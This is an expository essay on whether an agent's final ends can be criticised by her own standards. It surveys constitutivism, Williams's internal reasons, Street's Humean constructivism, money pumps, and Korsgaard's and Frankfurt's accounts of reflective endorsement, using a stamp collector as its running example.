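# Constitutivism and reflective endorsement: can an agent's ends be criticised from its own standpoint?

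## What it means to criticise an end by its holder's own standards

Constitutivism is the view that some norms for action apply to people merely because they are agents, much as the norms of chess apply to people merely because they are playing chess. If that is right, even what a person wants most, and wants for its own sake, could be defective by a standard she cannot disown. Other philosophers emphasise reflective endorsement, an agent's approval of a desire, end or disposition after considering it and its origins. On their view, an end is open to criticism if its holder could not go on approving of it after considering it properly. Humeans, named after David Hume, think both ideas provide less basis for criticising ends. Sharon Street, a recent example, holds that an agent's reasons are whatever follows from that agent's own values, and that agents share no values merely by being agents.

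The quarrel is over whether you can show someone that her ends are mistaken without bringing in a standard of your own.

### A collector of stamps

An agent pursues a final end for its own sake and an instrumental end because it leads to something else. Suppose a collector's only final end is to own as many stamps as possible. She works overtime, takes Portuguese lessons and befriends elderly dealers, all to get more stamps. Those instrumental ends are easy to criticise. If the Portuguese lessons will never bring her any stamps, she has no reason to continue them, and she will agree as soon as she sees this. Her final end is harder to criticise, because she doesn't want the stamps for the sake of anything else.

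Most people would say that she is wasting her life. That is external criticism: it relies on some view about what a life should contain, and she may not share it. Internal criticism appeals only to standards that its target accepts or is committed to. (The words "or is committed to" matter a good deal. Someone who accepts the premises of a valid argument is committed to its conclusion, even if she has never thought of it and would deny it if you asked. Much of the debate is about how far commitments of this kind extend.)

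The collector's pursuit of stamps could be open to criticism by the collector's own standards in several ways, listed here from the most modest to the most ambitious.

1. She may have a false belief. Perhaps she prizes stamps because she thinks an engraver cut each one by hand, and she would lose interest if she saw a printing press.
2. She may choose her means badly, paying dealers' prices for single stamps when an estate sale down the road has ten thousand for the same money.
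3. Her ends may conflict, so that she cannot have all of what she wants.
4. Her end may fail to survive reflection. She traces the passion back to a childhood campaign for her father's attention, say, and finds that she no longer approves of it.
5. Her end may conflict with a standard that comes with acting at all, and that applies to her whatever she happens to want.

If the stamp collector chooses bad means, we can criticise how she collects but not her end of collecting. A conflict among ends can give grounds for criticising an end itself. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, describe someone whose desire for leisure would frustrate a professional success that matters more to her, so her own priorities count against the leisure. But the collector has no end that matters more to her than collecting. If two auctions fall on the same day, she goes to the one with more stamps,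 which is only a choice between means to the same end.

Correcting a false belief or reflecting on her end could lead her to give it up, but whether it does depends on her psychology. She might know all about printing presses and her father and still want the stamps as much as ever. Philosophers who assess an agent's choices by her desires often "launder" the desires first, counting only those that would survive full information and a calm frame of mind. A critic could go further and exclude desires that are objectionable in themselves. Wallace and Kiesewetter point out that this gives up the Humean approach, since it assumes grounds for criticising ends that do not depend on the agent's actual dispositions. It also makes the criticism external, even if it is carried out as part of the laundering procedure.

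Only the fifth fault, if it exists, promises to reach every such collector, however well informed and however content.

### Why the criticism has to start from where she is

One could simply say that the collector is wasting her life, whether or not she can see it. The best-known argument for requiring more of a criticism is in Bernard Williams's *Internal and External Reasons* (1979). Williams distinguished two readings of "she has a reason to do it". On the internal reading, the sentence is true only if she has some motive that doing it would serve, while on the external reading it can be true without one.

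Williams understood both motives and deliberation broadly. An agent's "subjective motivational set" includes her desires, dispositions to evaluate things, patterns of emotional reaction, loyalties and projects, many of which may be unselfish. Deliberation includes finding means to ends, fitting several ends together by doing one before another, deciding which of two conflicting ends matters more, and working out what would count as an entertaining evening. It can also involve imagination, since someone who pictures concretely what she has been wanting may stop wanting it or start to want something new.

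Williams excluded motives that rest on error. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him holds gin, when it holds petrol. He thinks he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, but he doesn't, because his reasoning relies on a false belief. In later papers, Williams wrote that a person has a reason to do something only if there is a "sound deliberative route" to it from the motivations she already has.

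Williams's case against external reasons uses the example of Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story. Owen's family insist that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but he hates everything about military life, and nothing in his motivations would lead him there by deliberation. Williams argued roughly as follows against the idea that Owen could have a reason to enlist all the same. A reason for action must be something a person could act on, so it must be able to figure in an explanation of what he does. The mere truth of the family's claim explains nothing Owen does, since it was supposedly true all the while he was unmoved. His coming to believe the claim might explain something, but a man who really believes that family honour is a reason to enlist already has a motive to enlist, so the internal reading is true of him as well. The defender of external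 reasons therefore has to explain how Owen could arrive at the belief by deliberating correctly, since being swayed by his relatives' rhetoric would not show that they were right. Williams could not see what that deliberation would begin from except motives Owen already has, in which case the reason was internal all along.

If you tell the stamp collector that she has a reason to give half her money to a hospital, there may be no sound reasoning that leads from her interest in stamps to that conclusion. In that case, Williams thought you could still call her selfish or inconsiderate, and say that things would be a lot nicer if she cared about the sick. But he thought you could not also call her irrational, and he described that charge as "bluff".

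Williams also thought that we can seldom know that no route exists. When we tell a man who shows no interest in his health that he has a reason to take his medicine, we usually suspect that at some level he wants to be well. He also held that nobody can draw a sharp line between rational deliberation and something more like conversion. Internal criticism of real people may therefore be possible more often than it first appears. The collector is a hard case because her description rules out a hidden wish to be well.

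Philosophers dispute both what Williams's argument is and whether it succeeds. Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, set out four versions of the standard reading, found weaknesses in each, and concluded that most readers had misunderstood Williams. Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher, raised a different objection. If a consideration doesn't move someone, it may be no reason for her, or she may be failing to respond rationally to a reason she has, and Williams has not ruled out the second possibility. David Velleman (1996), in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, finds this objection cogent but adds that anyone who accepts it must say which considerations ought to move every rational agent, and must justify the list to someone unmoved by them.

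The difficulty of defending external reasons makes internal criticism look necessary. Even if external reasons exist, the collector could hear one stated, understand it fully and go back to her albums, and her critic would have no further argument to offer. If criticism is to move her by reasoning alone, without threats or rhetoric, it has to appeal to a motivation or commitment she already has.

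### From chess to action

Velleman saw a way for reasons to depend on an inclination, as Williams wanted, and still apply to every agent, as Williams's opponents wanted. If the influence of reasons depends on a single inclination, and that inclination is what distinguishes agents from everything else, then reasons would apply to every agent, because anyone without the inclination would not be an agent.

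Velleman takes belief as his model. Signs that a proposition is true count as reasons to believe it only for someone inclined to believe what seems true on the topic. But a person with no such inclination isn't forming beliefs on that topic at all, so the restriction excludes nobody to whom reasons for belief could have applied. He adds that the aim of practical reasoning must have some content. A game whose object was just "winning", with nothing that counted as winning, would not be a game, and reasoning whose aim was just "to do what there is reason to do" would be empty in the same way.

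Chess has become the stock illustration because it has an object with content. Katsafanas (2018), in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, gives the pattern in two steps, the first of which is a definition. An activity has a *constitutive aim* if every instance of the activity has that aim, and if having it is part of what makes something an instance of the activity. Chess has the constitutive aim of checkmate (or at least a draw). Two people who make legal moves with no interest in checkmate are not playing chess. A player can have other aims as well, and may pass up a mate in two moves to prolong a pleasant evening, but if she makes no effort at all towards checkmate she has stopped playing. Katsafanas holds that someone who plays to lose is playing a more complicated variant, in which a further aim overrides the usual one. That reply is slightly convenient, but this matters little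 because chess is only the illustration.

His second step is a principle he calls *Success*: whatever aims at a goal has that goal as a standard of success, and the goal generates reasons for action. If moving the rook brings checkmate closer, the player has a reason to move it, because she is already aiming at checkmate. By contrast, fines and the danger to other people give a driver a reason to keep to the speed limit only if she already cares about them.

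Constitutivists hope to apply the same two steps to action itself. If every action had some one aim, and having it were part of what made it an action, then Success would give every agent reasons that did not depend on her particular desires. The collector acts when she bids, haggles and steams stamps off envelopes, so she would have the aim too, and a critic could ask whether devoting her life to stamps served that aim or frustrated it. The critic would be judging her end through the actions involved in pursuing it.

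The comparison with chess may fail in several ways. Chess has written rules, but walking to a shop, robbing the shop and taking a nap do not obviously share any aim, let alone one with consequences for how to live. Ferrero, in the *International Encyclopedia of Ethics* (2020), adds that the norms of chess bind you only insofar as you are to play, and a critic may object that one could likewise decline to be an agent. He also distinguishes being good of a kind from giving anyone a reason. The nature of a knife settles what makes a knife good, yet you might have every reason to destroy a perfect knife that someone is using as a weapon. Similarly, showing that the collector's actions are poor examples of action would not yet show that she has reason to act differently.

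### Taking the means or dropping the end

Success has its own problem as a standard, because having an aim may not give anyone a reason to act. Suppose the collector intends to own a certain rare stamp and believes that she can get it only by robbing a museum. Way's *Instrumental Rationality* starts from what he calls the simple principle, that if you intend an end and believe that some means is necessary for it, you ought to take the means. It follows that the collector ought to rob the museum. Way's own example is a student who intends to pass a course and believes that she can do so only by cheating. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, because the agent creates an obligation just by forming an intention, and many find it incredible.

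The usual repair is to move the "ought" so that it governs the whole combination. You ought to avoid intending the end and believing the means necessary while not taking the means. You can comply by robbing the museum, by giving up on the stamp, or by coming to believe that there is some other way to get it. On this reading, the instrumental principle is the requirement to take the necessary means to your ends or give up the ends. *Normative Requirements* (Broome 1999) separated requirements of this kind from reasons and traced several philosophical mistakes to confusing the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) includes a case where they differ, in which a madman wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows which button will do it. Pressing the button would make his attitudes fit together, but on any view that ties reasons to what is really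 valuable, he has no reason to press it.

The choice of reading matters for the criticism of ends. On the simple principle, the end stays fixed and the agent must take the means to it. On the other reading, an agent who finds the means repellent can drop the end instead, but the requirement doesn't settle which to do. Most people decide by looking to their other ends, such as staying out of prison or not wronging the museum. The collector can't, because prison matters to her only as years without acquisitions. She will let this stamp go if the robbery would leave her with fewer stamps in the long run, but the instrumental principle gives her no grounds for giving up stamps altogether.

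Korsgaard and Joseph Raz prefer a third formulation, on which an end gives rise to an "ought" about the means only if one ought to pursue that end. This blocks the bootstrapping, but it presupposes a way of telling which ends one ought to pursue, which was the question in the collector's case. Way also doubts that it covers every case, since a man who decides against his own better judgement to pursue an affair still seems muddled if he won't take the steps it requires.

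Katsafanas thinks that constitutivists can accept the either-or reading. A chess player can meet the requirement by ceasing to play. Nobody can meet it by ceasing to act, he argues, so when the aim is that of action itself, the only way to comply is to take the means. But Kieran Setiya has used the same form of reasoning to object to the either-or reading. If the student is unable to give up her intention to pass, or her belief that cheating is necessary, then cheating is the only way left for her to comply, and it seems to follow that she ought to cheat. Most people take that as a sign that something has gone wrong. A constitutivist who wants the inference to hold for the aim of action needs to explain why being unable to drop an aim gives it authority in that case but doesn't give the student licence to cheat.

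## The Humean view: coherence is the only internal test of final ends

On the Humean view, the instrumental principle gives the collector no grounds for giving up stamps because no such grounds exist. She can hold false beliefs or choose her means badly, and if she had several ends, they could conflict. Once she has corrected any such faults, a critic who still calls her irrational is only saying that he dislikes what she wants.

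### The world and the finger

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume says it is not contrary to reason to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching ...", to choose one's own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest uneasiness, or to prefer what one admits to be one's lesser good to one's greater. The second example matters as much as the better-known first, because it shows that Hume wasn't defending selfishness. On his view, neither neglecting your own interests nor neglecting everyone else's is a mistake in reasoning.

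Hume argued that reason is concerned with truth and falsehood, and that only something that represents the world can be true or false. Beliefs represent the world, but Hume thought passions do not. Being angry is a state a person is in, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall, so it cannot be true or false. Hume allowed that we call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a false belief, as when someone is terrified because they mistake a coat stand for a burglar, or when it leads someone to choose means that won't work. He added that even then, strictly speaking, the judgement is unreasonable and not the passion.

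Hume could still think that a man who would trade the world for his finger was a monster. He held that we condemn such people by sentiment, and the condemnation can be entirely sincere without pointing to any error in the man's reasoning. (The example is also less fanciful than it looks. *The destruction of the world* (2011), a blog post on the passage, sets beside it the motto of a Holy Roman Emperor: let justice be done, though the world perish.)

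Hume's short list of errors leaves out failing to take the means one knows are necessary and having preferences that conflict. Modern Humeans usually count both as faults, which raises the question of whether Hume was a Humean. Elijah Millgram wrote a paper on that question, one of several that Dorsey lists in *Hume's Internalism Reconsidered*. Mason (2005), in *Hume and Humeans on Practical Reason*, distinguishes Humeans who want a general theory of reasons for acting from those interested in virtue. The debate about final ends is mostly about the general theory, whatever Hume would have thought of it.

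### Values with no further ground

Sharon Street has developed perhaps the fullest recent version of that theory, which she calls Humean constructivism. In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* (2010), she argues that constructivism can be an account of what normative truth is, and that its central idea is the practical standpoint, the point of view of someone who already values some things. On this view, a claim about what an agent has reason to do is true if it follows from within that agent's standpoint.

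For Street, to value something is to take oneself to have a reason to promote it. Her main example is someone who judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately and that getting on a plane is the only way to do so, but also judges that she has no reason at all to get on a plane. Street holds that nobody can make all three judgements at the same time and in full consciousness. If we heard a person say all this, we would suppose that she was joking, had lost track of what she said about Rome, or didn't know what "reason" meant. Street takes the instrumental principle to be constitutive of valuing in the sense that a person who openly flouted it wouldn't be valuing the end at all.

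Berker (2013), in *Applications in Metaethics*, reconstructs how Street gets from this observation to a claim about reasons.

1. If the traveller judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome and that a plane is the only way, and attends fully to the matter, then she judges that she has a reason to board one.
2. If a plane really is the only way, then by her own lights she has a reason to board one, even if she hasn't noticed.
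3. What she has reason to do "by her own lights" is whatever her own normative judgements set as the standard. So the judgement that she has a reason to board withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgements.
4. According to Street, withstanding that scrutiny is all there is to such a judgement's being true. So she has a reason to board.

An agent can therefore be badly wrong about her reasons. In one of Berker's examples, Beth thinks she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chilli and conclusive reason to live a long, healthy life. She doesn't know that the chilli contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. Street settles such conflicts in favour of the judgement that is more deeply the agent's own, which depends on how strongly she holds it and how close it is to the centre of her web of normative judgements. Beth's judgement about her health is presumably closer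 to the centre than her judgement about the chilli, so by a standard that is entirely her own, she ought not to eat it.

Justification also stops at the web of values. Beth can ask whether health is worth the trouble, and she will answer by appealing to other things she values, such as seeing her children grow up. She can question those too, but she cannot question all her values at once, because she would have none left to answer with. On Street's view, the question whether the whole web is correct, asked from no standpoint in particular, is incomplete rather than hard, like asking how far away Lisbon is without saying from where.

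Street rejects the view that a web of values is correct if it matches facts about value that hold whatever anyone thinks. Her best-known argument against such facts is evolutionary. Natural selection has heavily shaped what human beings value, favouring attitudes that helped our ancestors to reproduce. If independent facts about value existed, those attitudes would match them only by a remarkable coincidence, unless grasping the facts had itself helped our ancestors to reproduce. Street thinks that explanation is poor by scientific standards.

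Kantian constructivists agree with much of this but think that anyone who values anything is thereby committed to at least one particular value. Street thinks valuing commits an agent to formal requirements, such as the instrumental principle, but not to any particular value. If the stamp collector has only one value, no other value of hers counts against it, and Street would say the same of a perfectly consistent Caligula whose one value was torturing people. Maclure, who defends a version of Humean constructivism, adds a coherentist account of justification, partly to answer the worry that moral judgements could not be beliefs on such a view.

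Berker objects to the move from step 3 to step 4. Suppose the traveller judges that her brother has conclusive reason to get to Rome. From her standpoint, he then has a reason to board a plane. But her judgement doesn't give him one, since he may not want to go anywhere. The claim that her judgements settle her own reasons is therefore a further normative assumption, and Street says her argument needs none. Berker finds the same problem in the appeal to depth. Street replies that the question is about this agent's reasons, and that we should in an important sense identify an agent with her strongest and most central values. Berker thinks this reply still relies on a normative assumption.

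The objection seems to succeed against Street's account of normative truth, but it has less force against the Humean view of criticism. Internal criticism by definition appeals to the agent's own standpoint, and step 3 is enough for that. If step 4 fails, there may be truths about what the collector ought to want that her values don't settle. But a critic who cited them would be criticising her externally, unless he could show that she was somehow committed to them anyway.

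### Three trades and three lost coins

Humeans also apply the test of coherence to preferences, where failing it can lose an agent money. Suppose another collector owns stamp A and has 10 coins, while a dealer owns stamps B and C. She prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and in each case she would pay 1 coin to swap the stamp she likes less for the one she likes more.

| Trade | She hands over | She receives | Coins left |
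|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and 1 coin | C | 9 |
| 2 | C and 1 coin | B | 8 |
| 3 | B and 1 coin | A | 7 |

She has the stamp she started with and is 3 coins poorer, although she preferred every trade to no trade. She would rather have A and 10 coins than A and 7, and she could have kept all 10 by not trading. If her preferences don't change, the dealer can repeat the trades. Philosophers call this a money pump.

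It is hard to say which preference is the mistake. If she reverses her preference for C over A, her ranking becomes A, B, C. Reversing her preference for A over B gives B, C, A, and reversing her preference for B over C gives C, A, B. Each of her original preferences appears in two of these rankings, so none is incoherent on its own. Her final ends may be respectable too. Perhaps she prefers A to B because A is beautiful, B to C because B is rare, and C to A because C completes a set. She cares about beauty, rarity and completeness for their own sakes and hasn't settled how to weigh them. The critic can tell her to change something, but coherence alone doesn't determine what, even though each repair leaves her with a different favourite.

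A shrewd collector would see the third trade coming and might refuse the first, so cyclic preferences needn't cost anyone money. The deeper question is why a cycle counts as incoherent. Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, traces our sense that it does to two thoughts: that preferring F to G and G to H "implies" preferring F to H, and that preferring F to H contradicts preferring H to F. "Implies" is in quotation marks because preferences are not statements. If Hume was right that passions represent nothing, they cannot contradict each other any more than two heights can. Street is better placed than Hume to explain the incoherence, because she treats valuing as a kind of judgement, and judgements about which of two things one has more reason to choose can contradict one another.

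### Broome's challenge

John Broome thinks the cycle is a bigger problem for Humeans than this. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), he distinguishes extreme Humeans, who think only that no preference can be irrational, from moderate Humeans, who add that it is irrational to hold certain preferences together. Moderates accept that if you prefer the result of one act to the result of another, and have no preference between the acts apart from their results, it is irrational to prefer the second act. They also accept consistency constraints such as transitivity, under which someone who prefers A to B and B to C must not prefer C to A. Nearly all self-described Humeans are moderates, and Broome argues that their position is unstable.

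His example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences seem to form a cycle, but Maurice explains that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, whereas staying at home when he could have gone to Rome would not. He therefore has four options, which he ranks without a cycle, from best to worst: home having turned down Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and home having turned down mountaineering.

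Maurice's explanation is sensible, but anyone can draw the same kind of distinction between any options. The woman with the three stamps can say that having A after turning down B is different from having A after turning down C. If she does this with every stamp, she has six options, and each of her three choices is between a different pair. Since no option appears in two choices, transitivity doesn't constrain them, and she can call any pattern of choices consistent.

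Broome sees two ways to stop this. We could count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could let people describe outcomes as finely as they please but require them to be indifferent between two outcomes unless some difference between them justifies a preference. Either rule excludes certain preferences however well they fit with the rest, and a Humean denies that preferences can be excluded in this way. Broome concludes that the moderate must either allow any pattern of preferences among options people can actually choose between, or stop being a Humean.

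If Broome is right, a critic cannot use even the test of coherence without first deciding which differences are worth caring about. It would not follow that the critic could condemn the collector's love of stamps, because a ban on preferences between outcomes that don't relevantly differ is much weaker than a ban on wasting one's life. But the Humean would lose her principled reason for refusing to go beyond coherence.

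James Dreier answered on the moderate's behalf in 1996. He suggested asking Maurice whether he prefers the mountains to staying home because he cares about how each option relates to the alternative. If he does, the longer list of options is the right one. If he hadn't noticed the cycle, or noticed and didn't care, his preferences are irrational. We can also ask whether he would rather be at home having turned down Rome than go mountaineering, though nobody could offer him that choice. Whether Maurice is irrational then depends on his own attitudes, and no one has to judge whether cowardice is worth minding. But the test may need to be broader than Dreier made it. Another traveller might have Maurice's cycle because she gets homesick in Rome only when she could have stayed at home. Asking her about different ways of staying at home would not reveal this, so a Humean would have to ask about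 every option paired with every alternative.

Humeans can also reply that transitivity is meant to apply only to options described as fully as the agent's concerns require. Maurice may offer the list of three or the list of four, but he can't claim that both record everything he cares about. He is inconsistent given the list of three but not given the list of four, which presents a different decision. This shows that transitivity can rule out some preferences once the description of the options is fixed, but it leaves open how to fix that description.

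A Humean can say that what the agent actually cares about determines the right description, and that she can't invent those concerns afterwards. If the woman with the stamps really minds how she came by A, she has bought something with her 3 coins and has no complaint. If she is annoyed to find the coins gone and the same stamp in her hand, the longer description doesn't match what she cares about. Anyone who defines preferences by choices can't give this reply. It also has the drawback that someone with odd enough concerns will always pass the test.

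### Can a Humean keep the instrumental principle?

Donald Hubin, in *What's Special about Humeanism* (1999), observes that most anti-Humeans argue as if they bear the burden of proof. He thinks Humeans have earned this advantage by connecting an agent's reasons to her motivation in a way that other theories don't. But if everyone ought to take the means to her ends, whether or not she wants to comply with that principle, then one norm already holds independently of desire, and opponents can ask why others couldn't too.

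Dreier's answer is modelled on Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the Tortoise, in which the Tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but not its conclusion. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if the premises are true then so is the conclusion. The Tortoise still won't draw the conclusion, and adding more premises won't help, because he won't make the inference.

Suppose a collector wants a stamp and believes that bidding will get it, but doesn't see this as a reason to bid. Giving her a desire to take the means to her ends wouldn't help, because bidding would then be a means to satisfying that desire too, and she still wouldn't see that as a reason to bid. A desire can give her a reason only if she already follows the instrumental principle, so the principle can't depend on a desire. Other rules can, such as prudence. Someone who doesn't care about prudence might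 acquire a desire to be prudent, which would then give her reasons in the ordinary way.

This gives the Humean a non-arbitrary reason to stop at this principle, but it shows only that the principle has a special role. A sceptic may still ask why anyone must follow it. Transitivity doesn't seem to have the same role. If the woman with the three stamps wants to keep her coins, that desire could give her an ordinary instrumental reason to make her preferences transitive.

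Korsgaard (2008, first published 1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, argues that the instrumental principle, which requires us to take the means to our ends, cannot be the only requirement of practical reason. In her example, Howard needs a course of injections now to live past fifty, but refuses because he has a horror of needles. If his end is just whatever he most wants, and what he does shows what he most wants, then his end was to avoid needles, and he took excellent means to it. On that account nobody can violate the instrumental principle, and Korsgaard thinks a principle that nobody can violate cannot guide anyone. Hubin, in *Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, illustrates the charge with Saint-Exupéry's king, who is never disobeyed because he commands only what will happen anyway.

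We can say that Howard has gone wrong only if long life is, in some sense, still his end while he refuses the injection. Korsgaard thinks this requires him to be committed to that end and to believe he has reason to pursue it even when he is tempted not to. She concludes that the instrumental principle can bind an agent only if reason also requires that agent to have certain ends.

Humeans can accept that an end is more than the strongest urge of the moment. Howard may value the extra decades of life more than he minds the needles, and panic may still make him refuse them. Street's account allows for this because it treats valuing as judging, and panic can make someone lose sight of a judgement. Hubin replies that Humeans assess actions from the agent's own point of view, so they don't need a further norm about which ends the agent should have.

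Stephen Finlay goes further in *Against All Reason?*, arguing that a genuine instrumental norm must be one that agents could violate and that we could reasonably expect them to follow, and that no version meets both conditions. Street's principle seems to face the same difficulty. An agent who is fully aware of her judgements can't violate it, while Beth can fail to do what her health requires only because she doesn't know about the peanuts, and nobody could reasonably expect her to know. Finlay therefore gives up the norm and explains its appeal in terms of desires. This leaves opponents with no instrumental norm to argue from, but it also means that Howard, if he sees his situation clearly, breaks no norm of reason by refusing the injections.

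A moderate Humean can instead adopt the either-or reading, on which Howard must have the injections or give up the end of long life. Keeping that end while refusing the injections can then be a fault even if neither long life nor avoiding needles is a required end. Korsgaard's worry returns if Howard gives up on long life whenever he sees a needle and takes it up again afterwards, because he is never incoherent at any one moment but still dies at forty-nine. The Humean can reply that his other values, such as his plans for retirement and his love for his children, remain constant throughout and count against the lapse. But someone else might lack those values. Korsgaard needs an end that everyone is required to have, and her argument about instrumental reason doesn't by itself establish which end that is.

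## Reflective endorsement: ends tested by the agent's own scrutiny

The collector has only one end, so it can't conflict with any others. She may still drop it if she traces it to her childhood efforts to get her father's attention, because learning where an end came from can make it impossible to keep approving of it.

In *The Sources of Normativity*, her 1992 Tanner lectures, Korsgaard discusses Bernard Mandeville's ironic suggestion that politicians invented virtue to keep people in line. That could be a good explanation of why people behave morally, but someone who came to believe it of her own honesty would be unlikely to give up what she most wanted in order to stay honest. The explanation doesn't answer what Korsgaard calls "the normative question", which is what justifies the claims that morality makes on us. One family of answers, which she calls reflective endorsement, holds that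 we justify a disposition by showing that a person who knew the truth about it would still have reason to be glad of it.

### Turning a faculty on itself

Korsgaard finds a strict version of this idea in Hume. She calls any judgement that claims authority over us a "verdict", and the mental operation that produces it a "faculty". The understanding produces beliefs, and the moral sense produces approval and disapproval. A faculty's verdicts are normative, on this view, if the faculty yields a favourable verdict when its owner turns it on its own workings. (Hume never states this reflexivity test. She infers it from the contrast between the despair at the end of Book 1 of the *Treatise* and the good cheer at the end of Book 3.)

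Hume thought the understanding fails when we use it to assess its own reliability. Suppose you add up a column of figures and feel nearly certain of the total. Then you remember that you sometimes get sums wrong, so you estimate how reliable you are, and your confidence drops a little. But that estimate also depends on reasoning that could be wrong. Hume thought each further round would reduce your confidence until none was left, and since he took a belief to be nothing more than a vivid idea, no belief would be left either. The argument is shaky, because you could just as well have underestimated your reliability as overestimated it. If such errors cancel out, the understanding need not fail.

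The moral sense does better under scrutiny. Hume traces moral approval to sympathy, our tendency to catch the feelings of others. We approve of someone's character when we set our own interests aside and share the pleasure it gives to the people around them. A person who learns this can ask whether she morally approves of a capacity that works by sharing other people's pleasures and pains. She will, so the explanation strengthens her attachment to morality, whereas Mandeville's would have weakened it.

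Korsgaard believes Hume took the idea from Francis Hutcheson, who had already considered the objection that the moral sense's approval of itself is trivial. Hutcheson imagined a rationalist who points out that we judge moral senses to be good or bad, since we are glad to have one that approves of benevolence and would deplore one that approved of malice. The rationalist argues that this judgement would be trivial if it came only from our own benevolence-approving sense, so there must be some standard beyond it. Hutcheson replied that we can assess a sense only from a point of view from which things look good or bad, and that we have only a few of these: the moral sense itself, benevolence towards others, and self-interest. We cannot ask whether something is good or bad from outside all of them, just as, for Street, we cannot question all our values at once.

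Having several points of view makes the test harder to pass, because we can use each to check the others. Hume checked morality from the standpoint of self-interest. He argued that happiness requires some desires whose satisfaction pleases us, and that benevolent desires serve as well as any, are more pleasant to have, and make other people like us. His hard case was the "sensible knave", who generally behaves justly but cheats whenever doing so won't harm the system of justice. On Korsgaard's reading, Hume's answer again relies on sympathy. The knave knows that others would despise him if they found out, and sympathy with their contempt will tend to make him despise himself, whether or not he thinks he deserves it. If we can endorse morality from the standpoint of self-interest and from that of morality itself, she concludes, nobody can intelligibly challenge it from anywhere else.

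That conclusion holds for creatures with our points of view. Creatures who approved of malice, and whose interests malice served, could run the same checks and be just as satisfied with the result. In a milder case, a stamp collector who judges everything by what it adds to her collection will approve of her passion for stamps, because it adds a great deal.

Korsgaard reads Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) as a modern version of the same strategy. Scientists can hope to converge because the world is the way their theories describe it. Williams thought that ethics offers no such hope, and he compared a society's values to a dwelling its members have come to live in. They can still ask whether it is a good place for human beings to live, and use what psychology and the social sciences tell us about human flourishing to answer. Korsgaard's example is the ideals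 of masculinity and femininity. People who turned against these ideals complained that they stunted everyone's growth, and stopped talking in those terms. They did not usually argue that the ideals were false, or that aggressiveness was feminine after all.

A critic can use Williams's version to condemn values that a whole society takes for granted, which makes it more useful to her than Hume's. But it yields internal criticism only of people who care whether they flourish, as nearly everyone does. The collector might agree that she isn't flourishing but not see how that bears on her stamp collecting.

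### The lawyer and the later will

Someone can be glad to have a disposition and still see no reason to act on it in a particular case. Korsgaard imagines a lawyer whose rich client has died, apparently leaving his money to medical research. Going through his papers, she finds a more recent will, made without her help but valid, which leaves everything to a worthless nephew who will spend it on beer and comic books. She could easily suppress the later will.

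The lawyer knows from reading Hume that she would hate herself for destroying the will because unjust acts tend to bring down the system of justice, and sympathy with the public makes her disapprove of them. But she has also learned from Hume that such feelings follow "general rules", responding to what acts of a certain kind usually do. This act, done once and in secret, would not bring down that system and would pay for a good deal of research. The explanation of her disapproval therefore gives her grounds to discount it here. The prospect of intense self-hatred may still stop her from burning the will, but Korsgaard says the feeling will have lost its authority, because the lawyer would cure herself of it if she could.

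Her sense of justice has passed Hume's test, since she thinks it is a good thing for people to have. But she cannot endorse acting on it in this case, because the usual effects that justify the disposition are missing.

Korsgaard grants that the trouble comes most immediately from Hume's general rules, but she thinks it also bears on the whole method of reflective endorsement. Once the lawyer sets her disapproval aside, she feels inclined to do whatever will be most useful. But as a Humean she doesn't believe that usefulness is a reason in its own right, so she can question this inclination just as she questioned the old one. If endorsement gives our dispositions their authority, the particular motives that spring from them need endorsement too. Korsgaard therefore turns to Kant, who held that an agent should ask of each impulse whether she could will the principle of acting on it as a law.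 On this view, philosophers can use reflective endorsement to vindicate morality, and moral agents also engage in it whenever they decide whether a desire is really a reason.

A Humean could reply that the honesty the lawyer endorsed may be of a kind that doesn't reopen the question with every document. On this view, a lawyer who weighs the consequences of each will before deciding whether to honour it lacks that honesty, rather than having a refined version of it. *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents* (Barros 2019) defends a related view, that an agent is justified in putting her reasons through wide-ranging self-examination only under strict conditions. This may be sound advice about how to live, but it comes too late for a lawyer who has two wills on her desk and has already begun to question her reasons.

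The more serious difficulty is what an agent should test a motive against. Nagel (1996), in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, asks Korsgaard three questions. Why must the reflecting self decide anything, when it could just watch? Why must it decide on the basis of reasons, which apply generally? And how does it find out what those reasons are? Korsgaard's answer to the last begins from a person's practical identity, a description under which she values herself. Without some such answer, the demand that every motive be endorsed gives the lawyer a reason to keep asking but no way to reach a conclusion. Bagnoli (2021), in *The Sources and Stances of Moral Normativity*, doubts that endorsement can complete Korsgaard's argument. She treats the appeal to endorsement as a different strategy from the argument that moral requirements hold an agent together as an agent, and thinks it doesn't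 support that argument.

### Three addicts

Harry Frankfurt also starts from our ability to step back from our desires, but he doesn't require us to consult a law when we do. *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt 1971) calls a desire to do something a first-order desire and a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. Some second-order desires endorse nothing. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand his patients better, while being determined never to take it. A *second-order volition* is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves you to act. Frankfurt holds that only beings with such volitions are persons. He calls a being that has desires but no second-order volitions a "wanton". A wanton may be clever at getting what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires moves it to act.

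Frankfurt illustrates this with three drug addicts who have the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict also wants to stay off the drug, and he wants that desire to win. When the craving wins instead, he can intelligibly say that it moved him against his will. The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which one wins. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it began to fade. According to Frankfurt, he takes the drug of his own free will, even though he would have taken it anyway.

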